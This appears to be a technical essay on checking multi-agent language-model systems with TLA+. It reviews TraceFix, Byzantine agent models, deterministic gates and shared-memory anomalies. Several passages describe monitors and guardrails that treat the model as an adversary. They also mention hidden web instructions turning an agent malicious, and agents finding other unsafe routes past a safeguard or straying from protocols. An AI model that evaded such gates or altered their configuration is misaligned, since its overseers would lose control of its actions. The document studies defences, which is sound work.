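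The "no change" case in condition 2 means that the model can leave out much of what an agent does. An agent may write ten thousand words of reasoning, read twenty web pages and change its plan three times. As long as none of this changes anything that the model has a variable for, $f$ maps all of it to no change.

The same case explains why the theorem covers only safety. An agent that reasons forever and never acts corresponds to a model whose state never changes, which satisfies both conditions. Abadi and Lamport need a further condition on whole executions for liveness.

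The theorem also holds in only one direction. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) simplifies a model by replacing each variable's values with a smaller set of abstract ones. If a property required of every execution holds in the simplified model, it holds in the original. A property that fails in the simplified model may still hold in the original, so a counterexample can be a false alarm. Even so, such simplifications can make very large models practical to check. Clarke and colleagues used them to check an arithmetic circuit with more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states.

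### Agents that re-read, give up or disobey

Suppose the two participants in the lost-update model, which share one version number x, are agents. Each agent can still read x and then try to write the value it read plus one, but it can now also read again before writing or give up at any point before it finishes. The store still enforces the version check, and the invariant is still that x equals the number of agents that have finished. An agent that gives up doesn't count as finished.

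| Agents that have finished | x | Possible situations of the others | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | each is about to read, has read 0 or has given up | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| one | 1 | the other is about to read, has read 0, has read 1 or has given up | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| both | 2 | none left | 1 |

This makes 18 states, compared with 11 for agents that never give up, and the invariant holds in all 18. In one of them, both agents have given up and x is still 0, which is safe but means that no work has been done.

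Suppose the store accepts every write, and the version check is only an instruction in the agents' prompts. An agent may or may not follow it, so the model needs one step in which the agent notices the new version and goes back to reading, and another in which it writes anyway. The counterexample is the same four steps as in the original lost update. If the search continues past the violation, it finds 19 states. In the extra one, both agents have finished and x is 1.

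The instruction may well make this outcome rare, but it doesn't remove the step from the model. The step would remain even if the agent always obeyed, because the agent's check and its write are separate steps.

Adding a second language model to decide whether each write is acceptable doesn't help either. It may wrongly accept an outdated write, so the model checker again finds 19 states. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) criticises existing agent frameworks for this design, in which a language model judges changes to the shared state and a wrong judgment has no consequence.

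A rule therefore belongs in the model as a restriction only if something other than a language model enforces it. A designer can test each rule that exists only in a prompt by deleting it from the model and running the checker again. If the invariants still hold, the rule can stay in the prompt, but if any invariant fails, an ordinary program has to enforce the rule.

The theorem shows that the guarantee depends on very little of the agents' behaviour. A cruder model can record only x and which agents have finished. Its only step is an accepted write, which raises x by one and marks an agent as finished, so it has four states. When the store enforces the check, an accepted write in the 18-state model matches this step. Reading, re-reading, giving up and having a write rejected all leave x and the list of finished agents unchanged, so they map to no change in the cruder model. Both of the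 theorem's conditions therefore hold, and searching the four states is enough to establish the invariant. This would still be true if an agent first re-read the file fifty times or searched the web for an hour.

When the check is only an instruction, the mapping fails at the outdated write. That write marks B as finished but leaves x at 1, a change that no step of the crude model makes.

The invariant concerns version numbers, however. Whether B's new text keeps A's edit still depends on what the language model writes.

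### What the model has to list

Condition 2 is the premise that can fail. It covers every step of the real system, so the model has to list everything that an agent can do to the shared state. Some omissions are easy to make:

- **Other routes:** an agent that has a terminal as well as the store's write function may edit the file with a shell command, and no version check takes place.
- **Other writers:** a person, a scheduled job or an agent from another team may change the same file.
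- **Late effects:** a tool call may time out and still take effect a minute later, after the agent has already repeated it.
- **Smaller steps:** if a tool writes two files one after the other and the model changes both in one step, another agent can act at a moment that does not exist in the model.

Since test runs can't show that no omissions remain, starting from what the agents have access to is more promising. A language model can produce an endless variety of text, but it can change the shared state only through its tools and credentials, which engineers can list. The list is short if the agent has five narrow functions. If the agent has a terminal, the list includes everything the terminal's user account may do, and the practical remedy is usually to remove permissions from that account.

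### Three ways to represent an agent

Modelers can give an agent more or less freedom, and the looser representations assume less about the running system.

| Representation | What the agent can do in the model | What the running system must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | choose one of the listed actions when the protocol reaches that point | the agent never acts out of turn or off the list |
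| Finite vocabulary | send any message of the permitted types at any time | no message of another type gets through |
| Byzantine participant | do anything that its identity and permissions allow | nobody can forge an identity or exceed a permission |

A small publishing team shows the differences. One agent writes numbered drafts, a second reviews them, and an ordinary program publishes a draft when it receives the reviewer's approval. The invariant is that every published draft has the reviewer's approval.

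PlusCal has a construct for the fixed menu, called either/or, which Xia and colleagues use for their agents' decisions. After a draft arrives, the reviewer does one of two things:

```
either send "approve" to the publisher
or     send "revise" to the writer
end either
```

The checker follows both branches under every interleaving. This adds few states and produces few false alarms, because the designer expects the agent to take each branch sooner or later. But the guarantee does not cover a system in which the reviewer can send two approvals for one draft, or send an approval before any draft has arrived.

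The reviewer in the model has a finite vocabulary and can send "approve" or "revise" at any moment. The checker soon finds an execution in which the reviewer sends an approval before the first draft exists, and the publisher then applies it to whatever draft arrives. A language model could really do this, and only a program that rejects early approvals would rule it out. A better protocol puts the draft's number in the approval, and the publisher compares it with the number of the draft it received.

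This representation reduces the number of states in one way and increases it in another. The agent's position no longer restricts anything, so it disappears from the state, which is why the crude model of the store needs four states instead of 18. But an agent that can send at any time will fill every queue with every combination of messages, so a queue for up to three messages of five types takes on all 156 possible contents.

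A Byzantine agent can also use its tools in ways the protocol doesn't cover. If the writer's credentials include the right to publish, the checker finds that the writer can publish a draft without asking anyone. Removing that right fixes the problem.

As in consensus protocols, a Byzantine (malicious) agent still can't forge another's identity. *Byzantizing Paxos by Refinement* (Lamport, 2011) fixes in advance which processes are malicious. This excludes no behavior, because a malicious process can do anything, including behave well. The same reasoning is useful for agents. Suppose an agent works properly for an hour and then reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The model doesn't need a step in which the agent turns malicious, because an agent that is malicious from the start could have behaved well for that hour.

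All three representations appear together in *BPConProof*, the PlusCal model of the algorithm in that paper. It describes a Byzantine version of Paxos, an older consensus protocol in which leaders propose values and servers called acceptors vote on them. Honest acceptors choose among four actions and obey the conditions on each. Any leader can send any well-formed leader message at any time. A malicious acceptor can send any acceptor message that carries its own name. The model omits badly formed messages because honest acceptors ignore them, so they are another case of "no change".

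The message definitions in *BPConProof* show how much a Byzantine participant can enlarge the state space. With only two rounds of voting and two possible values, a malicious acceptor has 296 different messages to choose from. The model keeps every message ever sent, so this one acceptor can produce up to $2^{296}$ different sets of sent messages, or about $10^{89}$. Lamport established the algorithm's safety with a machine-checked proof, for which the number of states doesn't matter. Using TLC instead would require far fewer possible messages or a coarser description of them.

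Looser representations also produce more false alarms. Bensalem, Graf and Lakhnech, in *Abstraction as the Key for Invariant Verification*, refine a simplified model by analysing its counterexamples. If a counterexample can't happen in the real system, the engineer adds the detail that rules it out. The engineer can add detail about the store, the message queues or the permissions, but adding a rule that the reviewer would never take a certain action would bring back the assumption that the looser model was meant to avoid.

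### From free text to labels

A finite model can't contain every possible message that agents might send one another, so it can use labels, such as "approve" or "revise", that each stand for all the messages the system treats alike. Every message has to receive a label, so there should be one for unclear or malformed messages, and the receiving program has to handle it.

In practice, either the agent picks the label from a fixed list when it sends the message, or a second program reads the text and assigns one. Neither method is reliable, so the model should allow any label wherever the choice occurs. A wrong label then can't violate an invariant that the checker has confirmed, but the invariant covers only labels. For example, the reviewer might select "approve" and write underneath, "Don't publish until someone has corrected the sales figures." The publisher would read the label and publish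 the draft, which the model allows.

The label also hides how a message's text affects the agent that reads it. Clarke and colleagues show that checking a simplified model gives exactly the same answers as checking the original if the program's operations never distinguish between values that share an abstract value. A publisher that reads only labels meets this condition, but a writing agent doesn't, because two "revise" messages with different comments can lead it to act quite differently. The model must therefore allow all of the writer's possible actions after any "revise".

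Labels are more useful when an ordinary program sets them after checking a fact. Dantas and colleagues mention the common requirement that a user must authenticate before gaining access to data. If a login service sets the label "authenticated" after checking a password, the invariant means that users gain access only after a password check. If a support agent sets the label because the customer sounded convincing, it means only that the agent believed the customer before access was given.

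Language models can also produce well-formed output with the wrong meaning. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Choosing between two labels is far easier, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a reviewer would mislabel a message, but they do show that a program can't judge correctness by checking the format. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), which proves the safety of a system that checks agents' operations before they run, explicitly assumes that the translation from text to formal meaning is faithful.

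### Does such a loose model forbid anything useful?

One objection to this approach is that a model loose enough to describe a language model accurately may satisfy hardly any interesting invariants.

The objection is right about invariants that depend on the agents' good judgment. No search can show that the reviewer approves only accurate drafts. But other invariants can hold even when an agent behaves badly, because other parts of the system can refuse to act on what it does. In Byzantine Paxos, for example, safety doesn't depend on the leaders. Even if every leader is malicious and proposes different values to different acceptors, the group never chooses two values, because an honest acceptor checks that the messages it knows about justify a proposal before acting on it. Good leaders matter only for liveness, since a malicious leader can keep the group from ever choosing anything.

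Agents can act as these leaders, and conventional programs as the acceptors. An agent proposes a write, an approval or a payment. A deterministic gate (a program that always gives the same answer in the same situation) then compares the proposal with the shared state and accepts or rejects it. The store's version check is one such gate.

Letting agents check each other by voting would be riskier. A Byzantine protocol needs more than two thirds of its participants to be honest. If all the agents run the same language model, one misleading document could affect them all at once, and adding more agents would not restore the required majority.

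Several systems from 2026 base their guarantees on such gates. The proof in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* uses an induction like the one above. It treats the language model as an adversary that can propose any operation, and shows that each step the checking program admits leads from a safe state to another safe state. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that decides how much authority an input has from the channel it arrived on, and ignores any claims the input contains about itself. Because there are finitely many levels of trust, the proof can check every combination and show that no untrusted input can authorise an action. The result holds even if the supplier has deliberately trained the model to evade the system.

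These proofs hold only if the agents cannot alter the gate. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, lists the components its guarantees assume are correct, including the channels, the logging and the configuration, and requires that no model output can alter them. A system of programming agents can easily violate this requirement by accident. If an agent can edit the store's configuration file, then whether the version check is on is part of the shared state, and the model needs a step that switches the check off.

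A gate can compare only what it can read, such as version numbers, identities and labels. It may also block unsafe actions while the work still goes undone. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs replication. But it fits the theorem, which requires the gates to cover every route to the shared state and does not guarantee that the work gets finished.

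### Checking agents before language models

Researchers were checking multi-agent systems long before language models, but they usually had the agents' rules. In MCMAS, a symbolic model checker, the user specifies each agent's possible states, the actions available in each state, and how the state changes. AJPF checks agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans by exploring the program's possible runs. A language model has no comparable written rules or program for a checker to explore.

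Much of this older research also addresses a different question: whether a group of agents has a strategy to reach a goal whatever the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic, which MCMAS supports, can express this. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to systems whose probabilities are known only within limits. But a language model might not follow a suitable strategy even if one exists, and a safety invariant has to hold whatever strategies the agents follow, including bad ones. The question about strategies is also harder to compute. Berthon and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general if the agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, so they limit the agents' memory.

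An air-traffic protocol comes closest to the problem of unpredictable agents because some of its participants are people. Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, checked a NASA design in which a human controller and several automatic systems share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. They reduced the aircraft's trajectories to a few labels. For instance, one automatic system reports no conflict, a conflict more than a minute away, or a closer one. They also assumed that controllers never give a wrong instruction and that pilots always respond correctly and in time.

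The check took more than nine hours, so Zhao and Rozier built a looser model in which all the variables for the aircraft, including the pilots' responses, take random values at every step. Checking this model took about half an hour. Six of the eleven properties they checked in both models held in the looser one. One was that the controller and the automatic system never both control the same aircraft. This property therefore depends on the rules for handing over control, not on the pilots.

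The other five properties failed in the looser model. Three of the failures were false alarms, since those properties held in the detailed model, and two were real design faults. In one of the real faults, the controller sends an instruction just before the automatic system takes over. Nobody tells the pilot about the handover, so the pilot follows the outdated instruction, which may cause a new conflict. The designers changed the protocol so that the automatic system also sends an aircraft in this situation a command to hold its current route, which overrides the controller's instruction.

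## What happened when agents' protocols were checked and repaired with TLA+?

In May 2026, Xia and colleagues at Rutgers University published a study of agents' protocols for 48 tasks. TLC searched a model of each protocol, and then AI agents carried out the tasks in simulated workplaces. In the most successful setup, two agents never held the same lock at once, but almost 9% of runs got stuck, even though TLC had ruled out deadlock in every model.

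### From a task description to a running team

The team's system, TraceFix, starts from a task description in ordinary language. The description names the participants, the locks, the channels and the tools, but not the order in which agents should take locks or who should wait for whom. Claude Opus 4.6 has to work that out. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Claude writes a topology, a file that lists the agents, locks, counters and channels, with the message types that each channel accepts. A counter stands for something the team can use up, such as eight biological samples in a drug-discovery task. An ordinary program then checks the file for mistakes, such as a channel that leads to an agent that doesn't exist.
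2. Claude writes a PlusCal process for each agent, which sets out when the agent sends, receives, takes a lock or releases one. The agent's decisions appear as either/or branches.
3. TLC searches the model.
4. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the PlusCal processes, but not the topology. TLC then searches again.
5. Once a search finds no violation, TraceFix copies each process word for word into that agent's prompt.
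6. While the agents run, a monitor compares every send, receive, lock and release with the topology, and rejects any that use an undeclared channel, lock or message type.

Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. As Xia and colleagues point out, the same topology file defines the model and configures the monitor, so the two can't become inconsistent. The PlusCal processes aren't linked to the monitor in this way, so it accepts any declared operation at any time, even one that should come much later in the process.

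TLC checks the same four main properties for every task: exclusive locks, no deadlock, no lock still held by an agent that has finished, and empty channels at the end. Claude doesn't choose these properties, so it can't make the test easier by weakening them. But they don't cover the requirements of the task itself. For example, a protocol can satisfy all four even if it lets programmers merge their code without the review that the task requires. Xia and colleagues leave liveness out because some endless loops are legitimate, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft.

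### An analyst that finished too early

Task 3H is the largest model in the study. Seven agents write a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. They share six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in Claude's first protocol, with a counterexample of 97 steps. The essential ones are these:

1. The analyst answers one request from each researcher and finishes.
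2. Researcher D, whom the reviewer has asked for a revision, sends the analyst new data.
3. D waits for new figures, which the analyst will never send.
4. The reviewer waits for D's revised section.
5. The editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

A test in which the reviewer accepted every section the first time would not have exposed the error. Claude's first repair made the analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order and finish only when it had marked all four researchers as done. The reviewer had a similar fault, because it stopped after a fixed number of approvals. Claude's second repair made the reviewer wait until every researcher was done. TLC then searched all 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

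In another task, 6H, three developers each need a review. In the first protocol, the reviewer stopped after counting three approvals, which is an easy mistake to make. If a developer's code then failed a later test, the developer had to ask for another review, but the reviewer had already stopped.

### Which protocols failed the first check?

Of the 48 protocols, 30 passed TLC's first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The tasks come from 16 scenarios, such as software development, medical consultation and chip manufacturing, each with easy, medium and hard versions.

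| Difficulty | Usual number of agents | Passed at once | Repair attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 12 of 16 | 6 |
| Hard | 7 | 4 of 16 | 21 |

Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. Five followed searches that took too long, three followed syntax errors, and one followed an unread message. None followed two agents holding the same lock, presumably because the model's ready-made lock operation makes an agent wait until the lock is free.

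Six of the deadlocks came from a central agent that finished too early, as in task 3H. Seven came from choosing a branch and receiving its message in separate steps. Suppose an agent should continue when it hears from either A or B. If the PlusCal process chooses and receives in one step, the agent can take a branch only when that branch's message has arrived. Claude sometimes put a label between the two, which split them into separate steps. The agent then committed to one branch before looking at the channels, so it could wait forever for A while B's message lay unread. The repair was to put both in one step. A running agent could make the same mistake outside PlusCal by calling a tool that waits on only one channel.

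All nine tasks with locks and no channels passed on the first check. One was the classic "dining philosophers" puzzle with seven participants, each of whom needs two forks to eat and shares each fork with a neighbour. If everyone holds the left fork while waiting for the right, nobody can eat. Claude avoided this in the usual way, by making the participants take the locks, which stand for forks, in a fixed order.

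Agents do much worse when they have to coordinate without such a rule. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave five agents the same puzzle, had them act simultaneously and didn't let them talk. When the prompt stated only the goal and the rules, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs deadlocked. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. When the prompt told the Gemini agents which fork to take first, depending on their seat, none of 20 runs deadlocked. Designing the order in advance therefore helps a great deal, and a prompt can be enough for a rule this short.

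### Do larger models take longer to check?

TLC finished each of the 48 final checks in under a minute, and the median time was less than a second. The models had between 30 and 7.7 million states, so Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not track the number of states. I don't think their figures support this. Only three checks took more than 30 seconds:

| Task | Locks | Channels | States | Time |
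|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1H, shared code | 7 | 0 | 2.1 million | 57 seconds |
| 6H, code with reviews | 4 | 19 | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| 3H, survey paper | 6 | 17 | 7.7 million | 45 seconds |

Only five of the 48 models have more than a million states, and these are three of them. Half have 12,000 states or fewer, which TLC can search almost instantly. Checking time looks flat across most of the benchmark because most of the models are small.

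Checking time isn't proportional to the number of states, since task 1H took longest with less than a third of 3H's states. Xia and colleagues attribute the slow checks to the number of agents combined with the density of locks and channels. But task 2H has the same numbers of agents, locks and states as 1H, and its check finished in under 30 seconds. Some of the difference may be variation between runs on the same machine.

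The growth with team size matters more. The shared-code task has 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, so each extra agent multiplies the number of states by about eight. If this continued, the task would have about 134 million states with nine agents, and the search would take an hour at the speed of the 1H check. With eleven agents it would take nearly three days. Checking is quick for teams of up to seven agents, but the short times don't show that TraceFix avoids state explosion.

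### Four ways to run the agents

To test the protocols in practice, Xia and colleagues gave each task a simulated workplace with tools and a list of objectives, such as a successful build or a completed review. They could also make tools fail, for example with a compile error or a badly calibrated instrument. They compared four architectures:

- **Monitor:** the agents have the checked protocol in their prompts, and the monitor rejects operations outside the topology.
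- **Prompt only:** the agents have the same tools and protocol-based prompts, but nothing compares their operations with the topology.
- **Mediator:** a program carries out all lock and channel operations for the agents, so they can't break the protocol.
- **Chat room:** the agents have no locks, channels or protocol and coordinate by talking.

Each task ran under each architecture with two OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and the weaker gpt-5-nano, and with zero, one or two tool failures. Three repetitions of each combination gave 3,456 runs. These are the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row. Livelock means the agents keep acting without making progress.

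| Architecture | Objectives met, on average | Runs that met all objectives | Runs with deadlock or livelock | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 93 seconds |
| Prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 136 seconds |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 125 seconds |
| Chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 229 seconds |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, but more than half of its runs left at least one objective unmet. Xia and colleagues say this is because the mediator can't adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly. It keeps the team within the protocol but doesn't meet the objective. An agent under the monitor, by contrast, can retry or find another way to do the work, as long as it uses declared channels and locks. The mediator's runs still met 78% of their objectives on average, so they typically did most of the work and stalled near the end.

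At least about half of the mediator's runs ended without deadlock or livelock but left something unfinished, even assuming that every stuck run was also incomplete. Anyone who compared the architectures using only the deadlock column would therefore choose the wrong one for most purposes.

Both the monitored agents and the prompt-only agents had the protocol in their prompts. With gpt-5-mini, the monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. Without those rejections, more than twice as many runs got stuck. Many agents evidently strayed from the protocol, and a simple rejection was often enough to correct them.

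With gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points for the prompt-only agents and the chat room. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with absorbing half of the loss. But the prompt-only agents also had instructions derived from that protocol, and their completion fell about as much as the chat room's. The protection for weaker models therefore seems to come from enforcing the protocol. The monitor's rejections rose by 74% with gpt-5-nano, which fits this explanation.

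### Did the model checking itself help?

Xia and colleagues ran a separate ablation experiment on 15 tasks to measure the effect of checking and repairing protocols, because no architecture in the four-way comparison used an unchecked version of the protocol. For each task, they compared a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed, using the monitor with both. They did 270 runs, 135 with each kind of protocol.

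With the failed protocols, 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. These results are the study's best evidence that the search was worth doing.

The benefit was smallest when no tools failed and larger when one or two did, as one would expect from the errors TLC found. For example, a reviewer that stops after three approvals causes trouble only when something goes wrong and a developer needs a fourth.

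Task 6H complicates this explanation. Besides the reviewer that stopped too early, its failed protocol had a circular wait. A developer could hold the lock on the code and wait for the build server, while the agent that builds and tests the code held the build server and waited for the code. Yet none of the nine runs with this protocol ended in deadlock or livelock. Instead, the runs missed objectives, and the average share met fell to 79.2% with one tool failure and 70.8% with two. The repaired protocol met every objective in all nine of its runs. So the repairs clearly helped, but not by preventing deadlocks in these tests. The agents may have given up on a missing review, or the circular wait may be too rare to have appeared in nine runs.

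### Why verified protocols still got stuck

Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained under the monitor to agents taking steps in the wrong order. TLC checks a model in which every agent follows its PlusCal process, but the running agents only read that process in a prompt. Suppose the process requires an agent to take the repository lock before the database lock. If the agent takes the database lock first, the monitor accepts both operations because both locks are declared, and the deadlock that the order was supposed to prevent can occur. The model doesn't include this out-of-order step, so TLC's result no longer applies to the real system.

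Mutual exclusion held because the monitor, an ordinary program, enforces it whether or not the agents obey their prompts. Xia and colleagues counted no lock violations in the 864 runs with the monitor, with either model. The prompt-only agents committed 50 violations, and the agents in the chat room committed 2,419.

Step order probably doesn't explain everything, though. The mediator rules out protocol violations by design, yet 4.5% of its runs with gpt-5-mini still got stuck. Some of these may be livelocks, which the runtime figures include but TLC doesn't check for. TLC also treats a state as free of deadlock if some agent could take a step, but a language model might not take it. If it decides its work is finished and stops early, the other agents can wait forever for a message that the TLA+ model allowed it to send.

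Xia and colleagues say the most immediate next task is to close the step-order gap. The monitor would have to track each agent's position in its process and reject operations that come out of order. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces order for single agents by offering only the tools allowed at the current step. In a test, this prevented all unconfirmed booking changes, which prompted agents sometimes made under pressure.

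### When a repair simplifies the model

The five repairs that followed a timeout raise a different problem, because the check then passes but covers less of what the agents can do. All five concerned hard tasks with retries. Each repair either lowered the limit on waiting messages or simplified the retries in the model, while the simulated workplace kept the original retries. If the model allows one retry and the workplace allows three, for example, TLC never examines what happens after the second failure.

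Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and call it semantic drift. The ablation suggests that it matters in practice. Repairs clearly helped where TLC had found a deadlock, but among the tasks with timeouts, one showed no difference between the failed and verified protocols, and another showed only a moderate difference.

TraceFix normally limits each channel to three waiting messages. It treats this limit as an invariant rather than a state constraint, so TLC reports a violation if a fourth message enters a channel. This is a good design because if the search ends without a violation, no channel in the model ever holds more than three messages, and a higher limit can't change the result.

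Xia and colleagues also repeated the check with limits of five and seven on five hard tasks with many channels, but not on 7H, which has the most (24). Four of the five passed at every limit. The fifth, 11H, timed out after five minutes even at a limit of three, although the main results list it as verified in less than a minute. The successful check must have used a lower limit or a simpler model. But a lower limit can speed up a successful search only if it changes what the agents in the model can do. Otherwise, lowering the limit removes no states if every channel stays within the new limit, and TLC should report a violation of the invariant if any channel exceeds it.

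### How far do the results generalise?

Xia and colleagues' ablation covers only 15 tasks, with three repetitions at each level of tool failure. Results from teams of agents can vary a lot between repetitions. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared designs for two agents working on the same itinerary, and one design beat another by 18 percentage points in the first round of runs but lost to it by three in the second. The 17-point drop in the ablation comes from repeated runs, so it is more reliable than a single comparison, but it could well be larger or smaller on other tasks.

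Ideally, someone else would design those other tasks, because the same researchers built both TraceFix and its benchmark. The benchmark's task descriptions also name the participants, locks and channels, which a real project would first have to identify. The researchers invite others to try the pipeline on independently designed tasks.

The running agents also used small models from 2025. Stronger models would probably follow the prescribed order more often, as the difference between gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano suggests. But I don't expect greater capability alone to eliminate the problem. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's test, Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, still deadlocked in 55% of simultaneous runs when its prompt didn't prescribe an order. That test didn't use a checked protocol, so it doesn't show how often such a model would depart from a checked protocol.

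Xia and colleagues report that a single agent working alone took about 304 seconds and cost $0.10 to do a task, compared with 93 seconds and $0.19 for a monitored team. They object that the single agent loses the formal guarantees, but most of those guarantees would be pointless for an agent that has no others to wait for. The comparison covers only time and cost, not how many objectives the single agent met. Programming agents can also often avoid locks by working on separate copies of the files. Xia and colleagues recommend their method for cases where several agents have to share something they can't copy, such as a laboratory instrument or a production line.

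Nobody seems to have replicated the study, and the only follow-up so far appears to be a student project at COSMOS Lab in summer 2026. The students learned to write PlusCal, planted a broken channel invariant that TLC caught, and set out to build a user interface for the pipeline, but reported no new measurements of how agents behave. The study won a best-paper award at the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems, and WINLAB (2026), the Rutgers laboratory that announced the award, suggests uses in cybersecurity, data access control and critical infrastructure.

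## Which errors arise when agents read and write shared data?

TraceFix's agents coordinate through locks and messages, but many agents just read and write the same files, notes or records. Database engineers have long studied this problem using transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that should each behave as one unit. Transactions are serializable if their result is the same as if they had run one after another in some order. An agent that reads a shared plan, works on it and writes its part back behaves much like a transaction.

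Unlike a typical database transaction, which takes milliseconds, an agent can take minutes between a read and a write, and the tools it can use may change during that time. A database can also roll back an unfinished transaction, but no one can undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email.

### Four errors in a small model

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, builds a TLA+ model around these differences. It contains agents, memory cells and a list of available tools. Each operation has three phases:

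1. Read: the agent copies the values of some cells and the current list of tools.
2. Generate: the language model works out what to write and which tool to call. Other agents can act in the meantime.
3. Write: all the operation's writes to shared memory take effect in one step, and the operation enters a log.

The length of the log serves as the clock, so the first operation to finish writes at time 1. Khan defines four errors, called anomalies, and gives a small counterexample for each:

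| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example | Size of the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | an agent commits its work after another agent has changed something it read | an agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June | two agents, one cell, at most four operations |
| Phantom tool | a tool disappears after an agent has planned to use it | an agent plans to call a translation tool, and an administrator removes it | two agents, two tools, at most three operations |
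| Causal cascade | the system cancels an operation but keeps work that relied on it | a supervisor withdraws a plan, but a report that follows the plan remains | two operations |
| Reordered tool effects | an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it chose | a website opens to visitors before its database exists | one agent, two cells, one operation |

The TLC searches behind these examples needed at most two agents, two cells and four operations. Reordering needs only one agent, because it happens within a single operation.

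Stale generation has an exact definition. Let $i$ and $j$ be operations by different agents, and let $c$ be a cell that $i$ read and $j$ wrote. The anomaly occurs if

$$\text{read time}_i < \text{write time}_j < \text{write time}_i$$

and the value that $i$ read differs from the value that $j$ wrote. TLC's counterexample has five states:

| State | What happens | Time | Cell c | Agent 2's copy of c |
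|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | empty | none |
| 2 | agent 2 reads c and starts generating | 0 | empty | empty |
| 3 | agent 1 starts its own operation | 0 | empty | empty |
| 4 | agent 1 writes v to c | 1 | v | empty |
| 5 | agent 2 commits its work | 2 | v, unless agent 2 overwrites it | empty |

Agent 2 read at time 0, agent 1 wrote at time 1, and agent 2 wrote at time 2, so the definition applies. In a lost update, both agents write to the same place, but here agent 2 may write somewhere else.

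Taking an accurate snapshot at the start of each operation does not prevent this. Khan tested such snapshots with TLC, which found the same five-state trace after exploring 1,934 states. Agent 2 read the cell correctly, but its copy was out of date by the time it committed.

The definition is stricter than serializability. In the flight example, the final data are the same as if the agent had booked the flight before the user changed the date. A serializable system could therefore allow this execution, even though the user ends up with a ticket for the wrong day.

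These counterexamples come from a model with no protection, so they show that the anomalies are possible but not how often they happen. The same anomalies can also occur in larger groups, because the extra agents can stay idle.

### What did the proofs and live runs add?

Khan arranges protection in five levels. L0 allows all four anomalies, and each higher level rules out one more:

- **L1** prevents stale generation, either with locks or by checking at commit whether anything the agent read has changed.
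- **L2** also prevents causal cascades. It records which operations each result relied on, and cancels the result if the system cancels any of them.
- **L3** also prevents reordering, by holding back each effect until the earlier ones have finished.
- **L4** also prevents phantom tools. It records the planned tool's description and cancels the operation if the tool has changed or disappeared.

This order is a choice, since one could add the four protections in 24 different orders.

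The evidence that these methods work comes from proofs checked by Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs. Khan's 274 proof obligations cover both the methods and the programs that detect anomalies in recorded executions. Unlike TLC's searches, the proofs aren't limited to a few agents or operations, but they assume that Rust's locks behave as documented. They also don't show how often agents run into the anomalies.

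Khan also tested for L1 with live gpt-4o agents, which performed three tasks 100 times each. Without protection, stale generation occurred in every run where two agents edited and reviewed one document, in 33% of runs of a three-agent support-ticket pipeline, and in no runs where a planner handed over to an executor. Khan designed the tasks to produce this range, so the rates aren't estimates of how common the anomaly is in practice.

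Locks eliminated the error in all three tasks. A commit check that skipped operations without writes left it in 3% of the pipeline runs. In those runs, an agent read an outdated ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to shared memory, so the check never ran. Checking those operations as well catches these cases.

In the test of L2, a supervising agent could withdraw a plan that another agent had already carried out. Supervisors withdrew 120 plans in 600 sessions with three language models. The unprotected system kept the resulting work every time, and L2 removed it every time. L2's result is unsurprising because it removes such work by design, whatever the language model does.

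The reordering test used an existing component of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. When a language model requests several tool calls in one turn, this component runs them concurrently. Khan's task had five steps, from creating a database to opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps in one turn in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect out of order. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time and avoided the problem.

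Khan simulated the tools with artificial delays, so 22 out of 30 isn't a realistic error rate. More worryingly, the conversation record always listed the results in the intended order, so a developer who read it would see nothing wrong. Running the calls one by one, as L3 requires, removed the error.

### The disappearing to-do list

ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, which is built on LangGraph, had a lost update. Users saw a to-do list while the agent worked, but it vanished when the agent finished. According to the project's regression test, a later step sent an update with an empty to-do field, which overwrote the list.

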